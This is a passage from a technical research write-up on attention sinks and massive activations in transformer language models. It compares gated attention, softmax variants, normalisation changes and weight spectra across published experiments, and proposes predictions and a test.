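| One per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the values, before the head averages them | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The gate in the last row never falls below 0.5, so it can at most halve a head's output, and it leaves the sink almost intact. This is good evidence that the sink mainly serves to let heads add nothing, because it disappears only when the gate can do this instead. A gate on the values depends on the token a head reads from, so it cannot turn the head off for one query and leave it on for another that attends to the same token. It reduces the largest activation by a factor of eight but leaves 29.7% of the attention on the first token.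 Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks do not need massive activations.

Another approach changes the softmax. If $s_j$ is the score of token $j$, adding 1 to the denominator gives

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

and the weights can now sum to less than one. This is equivalent to adding an empty slot with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) tests slots of this general kind, which it calls phantoms, in models of up to 124 million parameters. The largest ordinary model put 6.0% of its attention on the first position, where the value vector was 0.42 times the usual length. Every version with a phantom moved that attention to the phantom, while a version with only a "projection gate" kept a sink as large as the ordinary model's. So it matters what a gate can do, and adding a gate is not enough in itself.

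Vemula cites earlier work in which adding 1 to the softmax denominator removed attention sinks but not massive activations.

An empty slot with a fixed score of 0 may also leave some of the structure used for attention sinks in the weights. For a head to put 90% of its attention on the slot when 100 tokens are available, every token has to score about −6.8. Unrelated queries and keys would have scores averaging zero, so the queries and keys would need components of opposite sign along a shared direction. The model would not need this if it could learn the slot's score.

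Learned key and value biases give each head an extra key and value that do not depend on the text. Tokens can attend to this pair as if it were another token. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested these biases in small GPT-2 models, and Vemula reports that they removed the massive activations. The learned key replaces the sink's key, so the residual stream no longer has to supply one, but the queries still have to point towards the learned key.

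### Changing the normalisation

Massive activations work partly through RMSNorm, so changing the normalisation affects them directly.

Sandwich normalisation applies a second RMSNorm to each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. In a model of width 4,096, and leaving aside the learned gain, a block can then change any coordinate by at most 64. DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that acts on each coordinate separately, based on $\tanh(\alpha h_j)$ with a learned $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the tanh maps coordinates of 10 and 1,000 to almost exactly 1, and neither value affects the output for the other coordinates.

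Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested these changes one at a time in 7B models, each trained on 100 billion tokens of web text.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Output normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Output normalisation, with input normalisation for queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
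| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

All three changes to the normalisation cut the largest activation by a factor of 7 or more, but at least 42% of heads still have a sink. Turning off weight decay triples the largest activation but makes sinks less common. With output normalisation, an activation of 520 is still more than eight times what one block can write without a gain, so either at least nine blocks write to the same coordinate or the learned gain there is well above 1.

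Sun, Canziani and colleagues concluded from the third row that models produce massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys. But the queries and keys in that model still pass through a normalisation, so massive activations could influence them as before. The values would change, though, if the value matrix is now applied to the residual stream at its full size. A massive activation would then give the sink a huge value vector, whereas a head needs a very small one there to add almost nothing, so training would tend to discourage massive activations.

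The same researchers also tested gates, and varied the information that the gate receives.

| Gate depends on | Gate values | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current hidden state | One per output number | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current hidden state | One per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current hidden state | One for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (fixed after training) | One per output number | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
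| Position only | | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Token embedding only | | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

These results agree with those of Qiu and colleagues, who used a different architecture and different training data. Sinks nearly disappear only when each head has its own gate and the gate can respond to the context. Gates that ignore the hidden state halve the largest activation but leave most of the sinks.

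Shrinking the heads also reduces sinks. With 8 dimensions per head instead of 128, only 4.1% of heads have a sink and the largest activation is 291, but perplexity rises to 11.3. With 512 heads of 8 dimensions each, which keeps the total size the same, 11.0% of heads have a sink, the largest activation is 1,205 and perplexity is 10.7. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that a head needs enough dimensions to separate a sink's key from the other keys. A model with tiny heads is also a worse model, so its spectra would be harder to interpret than those of a gated model with the same perplexity as the baseline.

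They suggest that the share of heads with a sink indicates how well training is going, because poor learning rates lower it and longer training raises it. Doubling the training text to 200 billion tokens raised the share to 63.3%, lowered perplexity to 9.5 and halved the largest activation. But the gated models predict text as well as the baseline with a tenth of the sinks, so the link holds at most within one architecture. The tables give only one result per setting, so differences of 0.1 in perplexity may be due to chance.

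### Massive activations in a protected channel

Vemula added a separate channel for the final answer because massive activations might occur only when the residual stream has to serve as both working memory and answer. Blocks write to a working stream $D$ and can also erase from it. A second stream $C$ collects copies of $D$,

$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1}+c_\ell\,P(D_\ell)$$

where $c_\ell$ is a gate between 0 and 1 for block $\ell$ and $P$ is a learned map. No block can overwrite $C$, and by the end of training the unembedding matrix reads only $C$. If the double role were the cause, $C$ should have no extreme coordinates.

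The table gives results for the 290-million-parameter models. The first column of numbers gives the ratio of the largest coordinate's average size to the median coordinate's. The second compares the largest coordinate's size on the start token with its average size over all tokens.

| Stream | Largest coordinate ÷ median | Start token ÷ average | Layers in which the same coordinate is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
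| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 | 92% |
| Standard model with query-key normalisation | 6.8 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Protected stream $C$ | 7.0 | 3.36 | 58% |
| $C$, with a six times stronger penalty on copying | 6.3 | 4.69 | 96% |
| Working stream $D$ | 17.8 | 2.63 | 50% |

The extreme coordinate in $C$ may just be a copy of the one in $D$. Under the stronger penalty, the coordinate became more persistent and more concentrated, which Vemula takes as further evidence that the model needs this feature. A simpler explanation for the persistence is that if blocks copy less into $C$, then $C$ changes less from layer to layer, so the same coordinate tends to stay the largest.

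The 160-million-parameter models showed the same pattern, with a ratio of 13 in the protected stream against 34 in the standard model. Vemula says the standard model's outlier gets more entrenched with scale, but it is unsafe to compare the two sizes because the larger models were presumably trained less thoroughly. Their perplexity is about 56, against about 41 for the smaller ones.

These models also still use ordinary softmax attention without a gate, which causes sinks because heads need a sink to add nothing. The result is therefore compatible with the gating experiments, in which massive activations mostly disappear once heads have another way to add nothing. Repeating the test with gated attention would show whether the start-token feature in $C$ has any purpose apart from sinks.

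### Measured spectra of gated models

A limited search found no published comparison of the weight spectra of a gated model and a matched ungated one, and the closest measurements are of activations. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) trained pairs of Pythia models with and without the gate. For a text of 512 tokens, they standardised each coordinate of the attention outputs across the tokens, then compared the largest eigenvalue of the covariance between tokens with the random edge. They averaged the results over layers.

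| Model | Attention to the first token | Largest eigenvalue ÷ random edge |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, ordinary | 8.4% | 18.4 |
| Pythia 410M, gated | 1.3% | 12.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B, ordinary | 14.7% | 24.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B, gated | 1.1% | 15.5 |

Attention to the first token falls by a factor of 6 in the small model and 13 in the large one, but the largest eigenvalue falls by only about a third. Eigenvalues of a covariance are squared singular values, so the top singular value in the small model falls from 4.3 to 3.5 times the edge. On this measure, most of the outlier does not depend on the sink.

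The measure may understate the sink's effect. If every token attends about equally to the same sink, the head adds about the same vector to all of them, and standardising removes whatever is the same for all tokens. Kim and colleagues tested this in the ungated version of a 1B model that Qiu and colleagues released. They found that directions set by the sinks account for about 6% of the leading eigenvector when they standardise the outputs and 64% when they don't. The sink's contribution is therefore largely a constant offset, which is mechanical structure.

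The gate shrinks all output directions by about the same factor in raw size, rather than specifically targeting sinks. It keeps 4.7% of the energy of the directions most aligned with sinks and 4.4% of the energy of the least aligned. After standardising, the figures are 74% and 95%. Much of the change must therefore come from what the model learns when it trains with a gate.

Gated models also keep weak sinks. When Kim and colleagues inserted an end-of-text token three quarters of the way through a text, it was the strongest sink in 99% of cases in the gated model and 95% in the ordinary one. It drew only about a third as much attention in the gated model as in the ordinary one. Gating reduces massive activations more than it weakens sinks. In the released pair of 1B models, the largest coordinate is 17,536 without the gate and 378 with it.

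The gated 1B model does not seem to hold more information about the next token than the ungated one. Linear classifiers trained to predict the next token from the hidden states did much worse on the ungated model at first, but the gap mostly closed when Kim and colleagues standardised each coordinate and trained the classifiers for longer. The massive activations had made the classifiers hard to train but had not removed any information.

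In ordinary models, weight spectra suggest that a sink doesn't require a dominant singular value. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) decomposed the product of the query and key matrices for every head in five models, including GPT-2. In the three models with 128 dimensions per head, the median head needs 66 to 75 components to reach a set share of the variance, while the attention scores computed on real text need only 10 or 11. The low rank of the scores therefore comes largely from the inputs, including any massive activation that gives the first token the same key in every text.

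This doesn't rule out a spike in the product, because one large singular value hardly changes such a count. If a head has 128 equal singular values, reaching 90% of the energy takes 116 of them, and if one is three times the size of the others, it still takes 115.

### Which spikes should disappear

The mechanisms behind sinks and massive activations lead to different predictions for each design.

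| Spike in the ordinary model | Gate for each head | Learned key and value | DynamicTanh | Output normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key matrix, reading the massive channels | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | Weakens |
| Query matrix, writing towards the sink's key | Weakens | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Feed-forward weights of the step-up block | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | May stay |
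| Up matrix, reading the average activation | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Unembedding matrix, frequency direction | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |

Heads in a gated model don't need a fixed key to attend to, so the key matrix doesn't need to read the massive channels and the feed-forward blocks don't need to write to them. The query spike should weaken but not vanish, because gated models keep weak sinks. A learned key makes massive activations unnecessary, but queries still need to point towards a sink, so the query spike should remain. In DynamicTanh models, 61% of heads have a sink, but no coordinate can dominate the input. The query and key matrices may still have spikes in these models, with reading directions spread over many coordinates.

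Output normalisation is the least certain case. RMSNorm normalises the size of a block's output but keeps its direction, so a block can reach the maximum of 64 only by putting almost all of its output into one coordinate. A super weight in the down matrix would still help it do that.

The unembedding matrix should still encode word frequency in every design, because it feeds a softmax over the vocabulary that none of these designs changes. The outlier dimensions that favour common words in the last layer should mostly remain too, though Vemula's results give some reason for doubt. Query-key normalisation reduced the standard model's largest coordinate, an outlier dimension, from 28.3 to 6.8 times the median, so a change aimed at attention can also shrink outlier dimensions.

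Some bands in the query and key matrices should also remain. In Llama 3 8B, Dewage and colleagues found a band at coordinate 2977 in 24 query and 22 key matrices, and one at coordinate 373 in 16 query and 23 key matrices. Neither coordinate is among the model's massive channels. If these bands serve some other purpose, removing sinks should not affect them.

Gated attention may also create a spike in the gate matrix, so removing sinks could move a mechanical spike from one matrix to another. The parameter counts that Qiu and colleagues give imply a residual stream of width 2,048 and a gate matrix of 4,096 × 2,048. Their average gate value of 0.116 corresponds to a sigmoid input of about −2, and their formula has no bias term to supply it. If the 4,096 inputs do average −2, the matrix turns the average normalised vector, which is at most $\sqrt{2048}\approx 45$ long, into a vector at least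 $2\times 64 = 128$ long. The matrix's largest singular value must then be at least 2.8. If its random entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, the edge is 2.2, so there would be a spike, and it would be larger if the average vector is shorter than the maximum. This would be the same kind of structure as the feed-forward thresholds in Phi-2, which also use a shared direction in place of a bias.

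### A comparison that would test the predictions

The released 1B pair is a good place to start, because it needs no further training. For each query, key, value, output, up, gate and down matrix, one would fold in the learned gains and count the singular values above the correct random-matrix edge. The next step would be to measure how much of each corresponding residual-stream direction lies on that model's own massive channels, because these may be different coordinates in the gated version.

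The edge depends on a matrix's dimensions, so it has to be calculated separately for each matrix. Kim and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward blocks of their gated 410M model from 4,096 to 3,584 hidden units to offset the gate's extra parameters, which lowers the edge of the up matrix by about 4% if the entries have the same spread. A second ungated model trained from a different random start would show how much spectra vary by chance.

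Staats and colleagues found that query matrices are further from the random curve than output matrices. If sinks cause much of that gap, it should be narrower in the gated model. If the gap stays the same, query matrices have large singular values for other reasons, which might include encoding meaning.

Adding a gate does more than remove sinks, however. It also adds a nonlinearity between the value and output matrices, and Qiu and colleagues found that a gated 1.7B model trained successfully at a learning rate at which the ungated one diverged. Any of these differences could change the spectrum. A model with the fixed gates that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested would be a better control than an ungated model, because its gates are in the same place but it still has sinks in 42% of heads. Comparing it with the model whose gates depend on the hidden state would come close to isolating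 the effect of the sinks.

The DynamicTanh model would separate the effects of sinks from those of massive activations, because it has many sinks but its largest activation is only 153. A spike in the ordinary model probably depends on massive activations if it is missing from both the gated and DynamicTanh models, and on sinks if it is missing only from the gated model. A spike present in all three models has some other function. The next step in identifying that function would be to replace the spike's coefficient with averages, as for the step-up block.
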